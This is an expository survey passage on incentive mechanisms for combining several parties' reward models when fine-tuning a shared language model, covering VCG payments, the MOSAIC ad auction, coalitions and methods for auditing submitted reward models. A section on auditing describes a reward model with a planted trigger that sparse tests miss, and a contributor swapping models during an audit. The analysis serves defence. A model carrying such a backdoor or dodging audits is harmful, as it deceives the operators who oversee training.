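William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard method between 1961 and 1973. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each party pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose one bidder values a painting at 100 and another at 80. The first gets the painting and pays 80, because that is what the second loses. The winner's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid less than the painting is worth to it.

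Fine-tuning adds a complication, because the operator weighs the contributors' values against drift from the reference model. Sun and colleagues treat the drift penalty as if it were the loss of one more party. Let $D(\pi)$ be the drift penalty, and let

$$W_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi)$$

be net welfare without contributor $i$'s share, calculated from what the others submitted. Let $\pi$ be the model trained on all the submissions, and $\pi_{-i}$ the model the operator would have trained without contributor $i$. Contributor $i$ then pays

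$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi).$$

The payment is never negative, because $\pi_{-i}$ is the model with the highest possible $W_{-i}$.

The proof that this makes honesty the best choice is short. Subtracting the payment from contributor $i$'s true value gives

$$u_i = \big[\, w_i v_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi) \,\big] - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

Contributor $i$'s submission cannot change the last term. The bracket is net welfare, calculated from contributor $i$'s true preferences and whatever the others submitted. If contributor $i$ is honest, the operator trains the model that maximizes the bracket, so no misreport can make it larger. The argument works even if the others lie, and it covers false group sizes as well as false scores.

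In the example of the two hospitals, an operator serving only the trauma hospital would reach a net welfare of 0.8473. When both hospitals take part honestly, the trauma hospital's value of 0.7537 less the drift penalty of 0.0534 comes to 0.7004, to rounding. The cancer hospital pays the difference, 0.147, and keeps 0.607. Misreporting still gets it a model it likes better, but the payment rises by more than the value does:

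| Cancer hospital submits | Its value | Its payment | What it keeps | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0.3), honest | 0.754 | 0.147 | 0.607 | 1.454 |
| (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.816 | 0.223 | 0.593 | 1.440 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.868 | 0.480 | 0.388 | 1.235 |
| Honest scores, but claims to be twice its size | 0.869 | 0.308 | 0.561 | 1.408 |

The hospital loses 0.014 by submitting (1, 0.8, 0), and net welfare falls by the same amount. The two changes match in every row because the hospital always keeps net welfare minus 0.847.

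The formula has to include the drift penalty. If the operator charged only for the trauma hospital's lost value, the cancer hospital would keep 0.575 by submitting honestly and 0.603 by submitting (1, 0.8, 0). Misreporting would again leave it better off, because the operator would not be charging it for the additional drift.

### How much freedom the operator has over prices

Sun and colleagues show that an operator has little room to find a cheaper or simpler payment rule with the same effect if the aggregation rule maximizes net welfare and is continuous, meaning that small changes in the total scores produce small changes in the model. Rules with a KL penalty meet this condition. Any two payment rules that make such an aggregation rule strategyproof can differ, for each contributor, only by an amount that does not depend on that contributor's own submission, a property economists call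 payment equivalence.

If no contributor can gain by misreporting, the aggregation rule alone determines how much a contributor's payment changes when its submission changes from one reward model to another. The proof makes this change in many tiny steps. At each step, a contributor whose true preferences match the starting point must not gain by submitting the end point, and vice versa. These two requirements put an upper and a lower limit on the change in payment, and the limits meet as the steps shrink. Group sizes complicate the proof because they are whole numbers, and no path of tiny steps leads from a size of 2 to a size of 3. Sun and colleagues get around this with a reward model that gives every response the same score. A group that submits it has no influence on the outcome, whatever size it claims, so the path can cross from one size to another at that point.

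Theorem 4.11 adds two conditions that an operator would probably want. The first is that the operator never has to pay a contributor. Every suitable payment is then at least as high as the VCG payment, because an indifferent contributor pays exactly zero under VCG, and any discount would require the operator to pay that contributor. The second is that honest contributors never end up with a net loss. There are then always some submissions by the others for which the payment can exceed the VCG payment by at most a negligible amount. The proof uses a contributor whose favorite response everyone else opposes and the reference model almost never gives. That contributor gains almost nothing from the final model, so anything more than a negligible extra fee would leave it with a net loss.

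The VCG payment is therefore the lowest that meets the first condition, but it is not always the only one that meets both. The theorem determines how steeply a bill must rise with distortion but leaves some freedom over its level. For example, suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the highest is 1. When the trauma hospital submits honestly, the operator could add a fixed fee of up to 0.286 to the cancer hospital's bill, and the cancer hospital would still not end up below zero, whatever its true preferences.

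Some aggregation rules cannot be made strategyproof by any payment. A payment can work only if a contributor who lowers its score for one response, and changes nothing else, never makes that response more likely. MaxMin-RLHF fails this test. In the earlier example, the cancer hospital submitted (1, 0.7, 0.3) and the model gave the detailed answer 12.5% of the time. If the hospital submits (0.9, 0.7, 0.3) instead, it appears harder to satisfy, and the figure rises to 14.3%. Any payment that deters a hospital whose true scores are the first set from submitting the second gives a hospital whose true scores are the second set a reason to submit the first. The full condition, cycle monotonicity, extends the test to longer chains of misreports, and Sun and colleagues note that it is hard to check for a given rule.

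### The experiments with Llama 2

Sun and colleagues tested the payment on two tasks with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the first, one group valued harmlessness in an assistant's replies and the other valued humor. In the second, one group valued the quality of summaries of Reddit posts and the other valued their faithfulness. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computation, they fine-tuned one model on each reward model and averaged the fine-tuned models' parameters in different proportions. The aggregation rule picked the best model from this finite set.

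The first group either misstated its size or subtracted some of the second group's scores from its own, while the second group reported honestly. Larger distortions gave the first group a model it valued more, but they also raised its payment. In every setting, the model's value to the group minus the payment was highest when the group reported honestly.

The paper's appendix gives figures for games with three groups, which value helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. These games reuse scores from earlier research instead of training new models. The table shows what happened when the first group misstated its size:

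| Claimed size ÷ true size | Value, sizes 3, 2, 1 | Kept, sizes 3, 2, 1 | Value, sizes 4, 5, 3 | Kept, sizes 4, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (honest) | 2.66 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.54 | −1.83 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | −2.51 |

How much the group loses by overstating its size depends on the game and on how far it overstates. If it claims three times its true size, it loses 0.07 in the first game and 2.94 in the second. If it claims 1.5 times its true size in the second game, it loses nothing, because the operator still picks the same model from the set.

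Sun and colleagues also simulated 100,000 games with five groups and ten possible responses. The first group raised its score for its favorite response and lowered its score for its least favorite by the same amount. A change of 0.001 raised the group's value by about 0.001 on average and lowered what it kept after the payment by about 0.00001. A change of 0.1 raised its value by 0.018 and lowered what it kept by 0.0056. For small distortions, the loss grows with the square of the distortion, so the payment removes the gain from a slight misreport but adds very little penalty. A contributor with another reason to distort its scores slightly, such as hiding a proprietary criterion, would lose almost nothing by doing so.

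The experiments test only two misreports, each with a single number to adjust, which is a tiny sample of the ways to distort a reward model. The small sample is less of a problem for truthfulness, because the proof already covers every misreport when the operator picks the exact best model from a fixed set. In that setting, the experiments could only have failed through a programming error. The figures fit the proof. In the second three-group game, welfare minus what the first group keeps is 6.51 for every claimed size. The experiments add evidence that simple misreports shift the choice among real language models enough to be worthwhile without payments. They don't show whether an ordinary training run gets close enough to the optimum for the payments to work.

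### The cost of computing a payment

To bill contributor $i$, the operator needs $\pi_{-i}$, the model it would have trained without that contributor. With ten contributors, that means eleven training runs instead of one, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing a model. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

One option is to replace $\pi_{-i}$ with the best of the model versions saved during the main run. This needs no further training, and payments stay non-negative because the final model is among the candidates. But contributor $i$'s submission influenced all of those versions, so a misreport could lower the first term of its payment. Sun and colleagues think this dependence is too complicated to exploit in practice, but they did not test this.

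The other shortcut is to train on the others' submissions and stop early. The undertrained model doesn't depend on contributor $i$'s submission, so honesty remains contributor $i$'s best choice. But the final model may serve the others better than the undertrained one does. The formula then gives a negative payment, and the operator owes contributor $i$ money.

The operator can also stop so early that it does no additional training and uses the reference model itself as the substitute. The same proof applies. In the hospital example, an honest cancer hospital would pay almost nothing and keep 0.754. If it submitted (1, 0.8, 0), it would pay 0.075 and keep 0.740. This saves the operator a great deal of computation, but it may have to pay contributors who agree with one another. For example, two trauma hospitals with identical preferences would each receive 0.130.

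### When training misses the best model

Soumalias and colleagues make the more basic objection that VCG payments guarantee honesty only if the operator finds the exact optimum, which is infeasible for a full language model. If training falls short of the optimum, a contributor may gain by submitting dishonest scores that steer training closer to the result the contributor wants.

Suppose the hospitals' operator stops training too soon and gets the model that a penalty weight of 0.4 would have produced, but still calculates payments with the intended 0.2. Honest submissions then give a net welfare of 1.440 instead of 1.454. If the cancer hospital overstates how much it likes the medium answer and submits (1, 1, 0.3), net welfare rises to 1.453 and the hospital keeps 0.012 more. Honest submission is no longer the hospital's best choice, because its misreport partly corrects the operator's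 mistake.

A contributor's utility is net welfare minus a term it cannot influence. Misreporting can therefore gain it at most the difference between the maximum net welfare and the net welfare that training achieves when it reports honestly, which is 0.014 here. The better the operator trains, the smaller this possible gain, although the operator usually cannot measure it.

The operator can also avoid the problem by fixing a set of models before seeing any submissions and then picking the best one in the set. This gives up on finding the best possible model, but the proof then holds exactly. The set may not contain a good compromise, however, and the operator has to decide what to put in it. If it built the set from the submitted reward models, as Sun and colleagues did, a contributor could change the set, which the proof does not cover. The operator would therefore need its own reward models,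 for qualities such as brevity or caution, to train the models in the set.

### An auction over candidate replies

MOSAIC, the advertising auction designed by Soumalias and colleagues, applies a similar idea to replies instead of models. For each user query, a language model writes a number of candidate replies $y_1, \dots, y_M$. Each advertiser scores the candidates, and the auction draws one with probability proportional to

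$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_j)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i r_i(y_j)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the candidates. The fraction corrects for replies that this model produces more or less often than the reference model would. The correction is needed because the reference model hardly ever mentions a particular brand, so the auction gets better candidates by adding short descriptions of the advertisers to the prompt.

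The payments follow a method that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987. Hold the candidates and the other advertisers' scores fixed, and let $a_j$ stand for everything in the expression above except advertiser $i$'s own score. Define

$$U(r) = \beta \log \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_j)}{\beta}\right) + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on advertiser $i$'s submission. The slope of $U$ with respect to the score of reply $y_j$ is exactly the probability that the auction draws $y_j$. The auction charges the advertiser the expected value of its submitted scores minus $U(\tilde r)$. An advertiser with true scores $r$ that submits $\tilde r$ is then left with

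$$U(\tilde r) + \sum_j \pi_{\tilde r}(y_j)\,\big(r(y_j) - \tilde r(y_j)\big).$$

This is the height at $r$ of the tangent to $U$ at $\tilde r$. Because $U$ is convex, it never lies below its tangents, so the advertiser cannot get more than $U(r)$, its payoff from reporting honestly. The argument holds for any number of candidates, even when there are far too few for the auction to approximate the optimal distribution.

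Soumalias and colleagues choose $C$ so that an advertiser with a score of zero for every candidate pays nothing and gains nothing. An honest advertiser's expected utility is then

$$\beta \log \sum_j \pi_{-i}(y_j)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i(y_j)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{-i}(y_j)$ is the probability of reply $y_j$ if the advertiser had stayed out. For the two hospitals, with their three answers as the candidates, this gives 0.607, the same as under VCG. The match is no coincidence. On a fixed list of candidates, MOSAIC's probabilities are the exact optimum of the total score minus a KL penalty, and its payments with this offset equal the VCG payments for a choice confined to that list. MOSAIC thus escapes the objection to VCG by reducing the problem to one that a computer can solve exactly in a moment.

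The researchers tested the auction on 50 user queries with 25 random seeds each, using two invented advertisers per query and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. With advertiser descriptions in the prompt, four candidates brought the replies closer to the optimal distribution than 20 candidates did without descriptions. With 20 candidates and descriptions, the replies almost reached the estimated optimal level, using about five times the computation of an ordinary query. Advertisers gained on average, and the auction collected a considerable part of the added value as revenue. Without descriptions, adding candidates did not make advertisers better off. The correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility was 0.8 with the offset $C$ and 0.4 without it. Without an offset, advertisers with nothing relevant to sell could profit from joining, and their descriptions would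 make the candidates worse for everyone else.

Advertisers' scores can be negative, so no choice of $C$ can guarantee every advertiser a utility above zero. A fairer comparison is with staying out, which can also leave an advertiser below zero because the reply may promote a rival. By Jensen's inequality, an honest advertiser's utility is at least the average score it would get from the same candidates by staying out. Joining can therefore hurt it only by changing which candidates the language model writes.

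The proof takes the candidates as given, so it does not cover what advertisers write in their descriptions. Soumalias and colleagues say these descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, which the auctioneer would have to enforce. An operator could use the same auction for hospitals instead of fine-tuning a shared model, but would then have to score several candidates and calculate payments for every question, for as long as the service runs.

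### Charging people for their opinions

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG payments to individual labelers. Each labeler reports how much they like each answer on a list by giving it a probability, such as 60% for the first and 40% for the second. The operator combines these probabilities into a single distribution and fine-tunes the model on answers drawn from it.

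Their example of manipulation uses a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gave to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. One labeler's opinion is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the outcome is (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, and the outcome is (0.6, 0.4), which is exactly that labeler's opinion.

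In the mechanism Park and colleagues propose, the operator picks the distribution with the smallest total distance from the reported opinions. Each labeler pays the amount by which their report increases the others' total distance from the outcome. By Theorem 5.1, honesty is then every labeler's best choice. The optimum is also easy to find, because the operator chooses only a few probabilities rather than the parameters of a language model. The way the reports are averaged depends on the measure of distance. With one based on the KL divergence, the operator takes the geometric mean of the reported probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one.

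The theorem assumes that labelers want the combined opinion to be as close as possible to their own. A contributor that judges the finished model by its expected score instead wants the model to give the contributor's favorite response every time. Park and colleagues say that a similar result holds when the operator combines reward functions. The method would then resemble Sun and colleagues' payment, except that the operator would choose among opinions instead of trained models.

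Labelers normally expect to be paid. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax them or a company could adjust their pay. Either might be possible for a few professional annotators, but volunteers would probably leave. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to an older alternative, peer prediction, which uses payments to elicit honest subjective judgments that nobody can check against a correct answer.

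### Who would pay, and who would pay most

VCG payments require that contributors can express their satisfaction in money at the rate the operator uses. Normalized reward models don't contain this information. Suppose a point of score is worth twice as much money to the cancer hospital as the operator assumes. The hospital then ends up with about 1.36 in money terms if it is honest, and 1.43 if it claims to be twice its size. Rich contributors would buy influence this way, and poor ones would gain by understating their preferences. An operator could let contributors state their scores in money instead, but then the model would openly favor those with larger budgets, which is normal in advertising but hard to defend for a model that public hospitals share.

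Contributors with unusual preferences also tend to pay more. If two trauma hospitals and one cancer hospital all submit honestly, the cancer hospital pays 0.144 for a model worth 0.616 to it, while each trauma hospital pays 0.046 for a model worth 0.869. This is the intended result, since the cancer hospital pulls the model away from what the other two want, but an operator that wants to serve minorities would find it hard to justify. When the contributors represent countries or demographic groups, as in the work of Srewa and colleagues, it is also unclear who would be charged.

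Some contributors may prefer not to join. In the two-hospital example, each hospital keeps 0.607 after paying, but the unmodified reference model is worth 0.7 to each. If they can use that model for free, both are better off staying out. The guarantee that honest contributors never end up below zero is too weak to prevent this, because their alternative is worth more than zero. An operator could solve this by using the reference model to calculate payments, as in the limiting case of early stopping. Every honest contributor would then end up with at least what the reference model would give it, but the operator would have to accept occasional losses.

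Sun and colleagues imagine contributors sharing the cost of training, but VCG payments depend on how much contributors disagree, not on that cost. Two identical trauma hospitals would pay only 0.017 each under the ordinary formula. If payments exceed costs, the operator cannot simply divide the surplus among the contributors. With an equal refund, the cancer hospital would end up with 0.754 by submitting honestly and 0.772 by submitting (1, 0.8, 0), so misreporting would again be profitable. The operator can safely return money only in amounts that do not depend on the recipient's own submission.

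### Coalitions and split identities

A strategyproof rule protects against a contributor that acts alone and under one name. If the two hospitals coordinate, they can easily defeat the payments. Suppose both submit (0, 1, 0), as if they cared only about the medium answer. The model then gives that answer almost every time, which is worth 0.800 to each hospital. According to the submissions, neither hospital harms the other, so each pays only 0.003 and keeps 0.797 instead of 0.607. The operator loses most of its revenue, and net welfare falls from 1.454 to 1.380 because the model drifts further.

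The agreement is not quite stable. If the cancer hospital secretly submits its true scores, it keeps 0.801. Its partner's payment rises to 0.245, leaving the partner with 0.546, less than it would have kept if both had been honest. But the cancer hospital gains only 0.004 by cheating, and two hospitals that expect to work together again would probably resist doing so.

A single contributor can also act as a coalition by registering under several names. If the cancer hospital registers under two names and submits its true scores under both, the model is the same as when it claims to be twice its size. The operator charges the hospital 0.308 for making that claim under one name, but charges the two names a total of only 0.091, because each pays only for the harm it adds to what the other has already done. The hospital keeps 0.778, compared with 0.607 for honest submission under one name. With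 three names, the total bill falls to 0.079 and the hospital keeps 0.845.

MOSAIC has the same weakness, since its payments equal VCG payments on the list of candidates. An operator therefore has to verify who its contributors are before relying on payments. This is manageable for licensed hospitals or the departments of one company, but much harder for advertisers that can set up new firms cheaply. Matching submissions don't prove that one party is behind them, because two trauma hospitals may honestly want the same thing.

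## Checking submitted reward models for distortion

A distorted reward model can be identical to an honest one from another group. The cancer hospital's true scores for detailed, medium and brief answers are (1, 0.8, 0.3), and it gains by submitting (1, 0.8, 0). Another hospital, whose staff find brief answers worthless, would submit the same scores honestly. The operator therefore can't detect the distortion from the reward model alone and needs outside evidence, such as new judgments from the group's members.

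*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models a person who judges carefully part of the time and otherwise picks at random. If this person picks one kind of response in 60% of comparisons, they may be fully attentive with a mild preference, or they may have an absolute preference but pay attention only a fifth of the time, since $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct.

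### Differences that do not affect behavior

Before comparing two reward models, the operator should remove differences that don't affect the fine-tuned model. For example, a constant added to all of a contributor's scores for one prompt cancels in the closed-form solution, as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula.

These constants do matter if the operator also compares scores across prompts, for example to choose training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to select the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then subtracted each model's average score for a prompt from all its scores for that prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. An operator that filters data this way has to audit the constants too, since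 a contributor could use them to promote the prompts it cares about.

Multiplying all scores by a positive factor does not change the best response when an operator trains on one reward model without a drift penalty. In a shared process, the same change is the simplest form of exaggeration. This difference limits what an operator can learn from the published distance measures, which researchers designed for a single reward function.

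### Distances between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. Their definition covers tasks with many steps. For single responses to prompts, it amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and then computing the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted scores:

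$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated scores and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The table gives the distance between the cancer hospital's true scores and several misreports, with the three answers weighted equally. It also gives the cancer hospital's gain from each misreport when the trauma hospital reports honestly and the operator charges nothing.

| Cancer hospital submits | Distance from its true scores | Gain from the misreport |
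|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.37 | 0.114 |
| (2, 1.6, 0.6), where the operator sets no cap | 0 | 0.115 |

The most profitable misreport is at distance zero from the hospital's true scores, because it only doubles them. Doubling one hospital's scores still changes the balance between the hospitals, and the distance between the true total and the total after doubling is 0.45. The distance between the totals is what matters for the fine-tuned model, but the operator cannot compute it without knowing every hospital's true scores.

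Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits the loss from training on one and judging the result by the other. The limit depends on the sample of responses used to compare them. If a trained model gives some response 10% of the time, but that response makes up only 0.1% of the sample, the guarantee becomes at least a hundred times weaker. An operator should therefore include responses that the fine-tuned model is likely to give, not only typical responses from the reference model.

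*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible models in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so that loss is small exactly when the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random decision problems, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distance from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which accounts for how a task moves from one step to the next, also scored 0.78. For single responses there are no later steps, and the three measures are nearly the same. All three give a distance of zero when one reward function is a pure rescaling of the other.

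Estimation errors can also make equivalent reward functions look different. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, and 1.7 between exactly opposite functions. An operator needs to know what distances honest training produces, and can find out by training several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds.

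According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distance measures are particularly suitable when true rewards are available, but an operator has only an estimate of a group's true preferences. If that estimate is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then by the triangle inequality a submission at distance $d$ from the estimate is at least $d - \varepsilon$ from the truth. With an error of 0.1, the operator could detect (1, 0, 0) but not (1, 0.8, 0), although the second misreport brings more than half the gain of the first.

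### Fresh comparisons from the group's members

The most direct check is to ask the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent. The operator picks members of the group at random, shows them new pairs of responses, and compares their choices with the submitted model's scores.

To detect exaggeration, the operator has to check the size of the gaps between scores. Counting how often the higher-scoring response wins is not enough, because a contributor can distort the gaps and still rank the responses correctly. The cancer hospital, for example, can gain about 0.06 by submitting (1, 0.8, 0) or about 0.09 by submitting (1, 0.40, 0), and both submissions rank all three answers correctly. If a contributor reports a true gap of 1 as 3, members will choose the better response 73% of the time instead of the predicted 95%. About 16 comparisons are enough to separate these rates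 by two standard errors, but distinguishing a gap of 1.2 from a gap of 1 takes about 560.

The operator can collect members' choices on many different pairs instead of repeating one pair hundreds of times. It can then find the single factor that makes the submitted gaps best fit those choices when they are multiplied by it. A factor of 0.5 means the submitted gaps are about twice as large as the choices support.

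This works only if the scores are still on the Bradley–Terry scale. Once a contributor has rescaled its model to a maximum of 1, the operator can check only the ratios between gaps. In the cancer hospital's true scores, the gap between medium and brief is 2.5 times the gap between detailed and medium. In (1, 0.8, 0), it is 4 times the gap. An operator that wants to check overall strength should therefore ask for the original scores and rescale them itself.

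Members of a group may also benefit when it exaggerates. If a hospital tells its staff always to choose the detailed answer, their choices will support an inflated gap. Random selection makes coaching harder but does not prevent it. Even honest choices show only how reliably members prefer one response, not how strongly. A staff that unanimously but mildly prefers detailed answers produces the same labels as one that considers brief answers dangerous.

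### Scores on unfamiliar responses

The operator can look for distortion in scores that no comparison covers by testing the reward model on responses unlike those in the contributor's training data. But honestly submitted reward models also make large errors on such responses. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), ordinary reward models chose the better response 98% of the time on familiar data, 92% after changes in wording, and 56% in a different domain, which is little better than chance.

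Reward models can also misjudge answers when prompts differ only slightly. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) paired similar prompts that needed different answers, such as questions about the primary colors in additive and subtractive color. Reward models with 7 billion parameters chose the right answer about 54% of the time, compared with 83% for people. These models are old, but the result shows how an honest contributor can submit scores that look absurd.

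A fairer test compares the submission with several reward models that the operator trains on fresh comparisons from the members. The operator has reason to investigate if those models agree closely with each other and the submission differs from them. If the models disagree widely, an unusual score is only weak evidence of the contributor's intentions.

A reward model with good average accuracy can also contain a planted trigger, a rare feature that its contributor has trained it to score very highly. Suppose the feature occurs in one response in 10,000. A test of 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including it. If the feature adds one point to the total score, fine-tuning raises its frequency to about 1 in 70 with a penalty weight of 0.2, and to 69% with a penalty weight of 0.1. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that a test set covers one distribution of responses, and optimizing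 the reward function changes that distribution. The operator should therefore repeat its checks on responses from the fine-tuned model.

### Leaving one submission out

The operator can measure a contributor's influence by comparing the final model with the one it would have trained without that contributor. An operator that charges VCG payments may already have the second model. Otherwise, it can estimate the response probabilities from the closed-form solution,

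$$\pi_{-i}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w_i\,\tilde r_i(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

by sampling responses from the final model and re-weighting them. This needs no further training, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the contributor has a large influence, because a few samples then carry most of the weight.

High influence is a poor sign of dishonesty. Suppose one cancer hospital and two trauma hospitals share a model, and all are honest. Adding the cancer hospital shifts 51% of the probability from some answers to others, so its influence is 51%. Each trauma hospital's influence is 22%. If one trauma hospital lowers its worst score to zero, its influence is still 22% after rounding, and rises to 81% only if the hospital submits (0, 0, 1). Flagging every hospital with influence above 50% would therefore catch the extreme misreport, but it would miss the mild one and flag the honest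 cancer hospital.

A participant that registers under several names is harder to detect. If the cancer hospital registers twice alongside one trauma hospital, each of its registrations appears to shift 22% of the probability, although together they shift 70%. The operator can find such cases by leaving out groups of similar submissions, but this requires many more comparisons.

Leaving out a submission is more useful for deciding which answers to check. The operator can find the prompts on which a group's submission changes the model's answers most, then ask the group's members about those answers. If they dislike the changes their own reward model caused, something is wrong with the submission.

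### Searching for hidden preferences

Each of these checks starts with responses that the operator has chosen. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) looks for the features that a reward model favors, without using a fixed list of possibilities. It gives a language model, called the explainer, a prompt and two responses, and tells it which response scored higher. The explainer then suggests specific reasons for the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

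A second language model then tests each suggestion by editing the responses. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A suggestion passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. In one example, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer about flying cattle raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. He and colleagues trained the explainer first on suggestions from GPT-4o, and then to prefer suggestions that pass.

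They evaluated three explanations for each of 300 new pairs of responses. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an earlier method with predefined features. Before it was trained on test results, the best explainer reached 32.3%. Because more than half of even the best explainer's suggestions failed, an operator should treat them as hypotheses and keep only those that pass both tests.

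He and colleagues also searched for undesirable preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs, they identified six, including preferences for padding, polished language and restating the user's situation. They then rewrote inferior responses to appeal to these preferences and trained the reward model to score them below better responses. On a test of resistance to such tricks, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on an equal amount of general data. On a test of general judgment, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. For a newer reward model that started with a higher score on the first test, the gain on that test was only about one percentage point.

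The targets were ordinary public reward models, and nobody had tried to hide a preference in them. The explainer starts from visible differences between two responses, so it will probably miss a trigger that appears in none of the pairs. It also cannot tell an unwanted bias from a legitimate taste, such as the polished language a law firm may want, so the operator can show the contributor the confirmed features and ask whether its members want them.

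The method needs only scores, so an operator can use it even when the contributor keeps the reward model, as in the system of Lu and colleagues. But the contributor could then use one reward model during the audit and another during training. The operator can reduce this risk by mixing audit questions into the training run.

### Paying contributors for agreement

Peer prediction pays or penalizes each party according to how well its report fits or helps to predict the reports of others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for online ratings.

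*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to companies that train a model together while competing for customers. In its simplest game, $N$ players each hold some data and want to estimate an unknown average. Each sends its own estimate to a server, which returns the mean. A player benefits from an accurate final estimate and from its rivals' errors, so it may add noise to the estimate it sends. Because it knows what noise it added, it can remove the effect from the mean it receives.

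Without penalties, the game has no equilibrium in which all the manipulations are finite. As long as the others give any weight to the server's mean, a player gains by adding still more noise. Dorner and colleagues therefore charge each player

$$C\,\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2,$$

where $m_i$ is its message and $\bar m$ is the mean, and refund it the average charge of the other players. Suppose a player adds noise with an average squared size of $\alpha^2$. This raises its rivals' squared error by at most $\alpha^2/N^2$, which is its gain. Its own charge rises by $C(N-1)^2\alpha^2/N^2$ and its refund by $C\alpha^2/N^2$. Noise therefore costs more than it brings in when

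$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}.$$

With ten players, $C$ only has to exceed 1/80. Theorem 5.1 shows that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and that the expected net payment in this equilibrium is zero. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is a best choice only if the others are honest too.

In a version without money, the server sends less accurate answers to players who send suspicious messages. The original theorem contained an error, which the researchers found while using a language model to help translate their results into the proof checker Lean. A player that ignores the server's answer loses nothing when the answer becomes less accurate, so it can add unlimited noise. The corrected theorem requires players to give the answer at least some weight.

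Theorem 6.1 shows that large enough penalties can keep the noise below any chosen level in training over many rounds, assuming a well-behaved loss function and players that fix their noise levels in advance. Dorner and colleagues also tested the penalties on neural networks that recognize handwriting or classify the sentiment of tweets. When the penalties were large enough, players did best by adding almost no noise. In the handwriting task, 90% of honest players paid less than 0.006 on average over the whole run, whereas heavy noise from a third of the players raised the loss by 0.042. Replacing the mean with a median, a common defense against a corrupt minority, did not remove the incentive to add noise, because players could do as much damage by adding more of it.

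These results are about data and model updates, and they assume all players are estimating the same thing. If the penalty were applied to reward models, it would fall on players with unusual preferences. Suppose nine trauma hospitals and one cancer hospital all submit honestly. The squared distance from the mean scores is 0.794 for the cancer hospital and 0.0098 for each trauma hospital. After refunds, the cancer hospital pays $0.784C$ and each trauma hospital receives $0.087C$. The cancer hospital could avoid the charge by copying the others' scores. If all nine trauma hospitals exaggerated in the same way, the mean would move with them and the cancer hospital would pay more.

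Dorner and colleagues warn that honest participants with unusual data may have to make large payments or may stay away. They recommend keeping penalties low and applying them only to firms.

A newer method has the same limitation. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that pays two participants when their reports on the same task match and subtracts a payment when their reports on two unrelated tasks match. The subtraction removes any reward for always giving the same popular answer. The new rule pays only for identical reports, whereas an earlier version, correlated agreement, rewards any pair of reports that occurs more often than chance. Under the earlier version, a participant that reverses all its labels still produces a regular pattern and collects the full reward.

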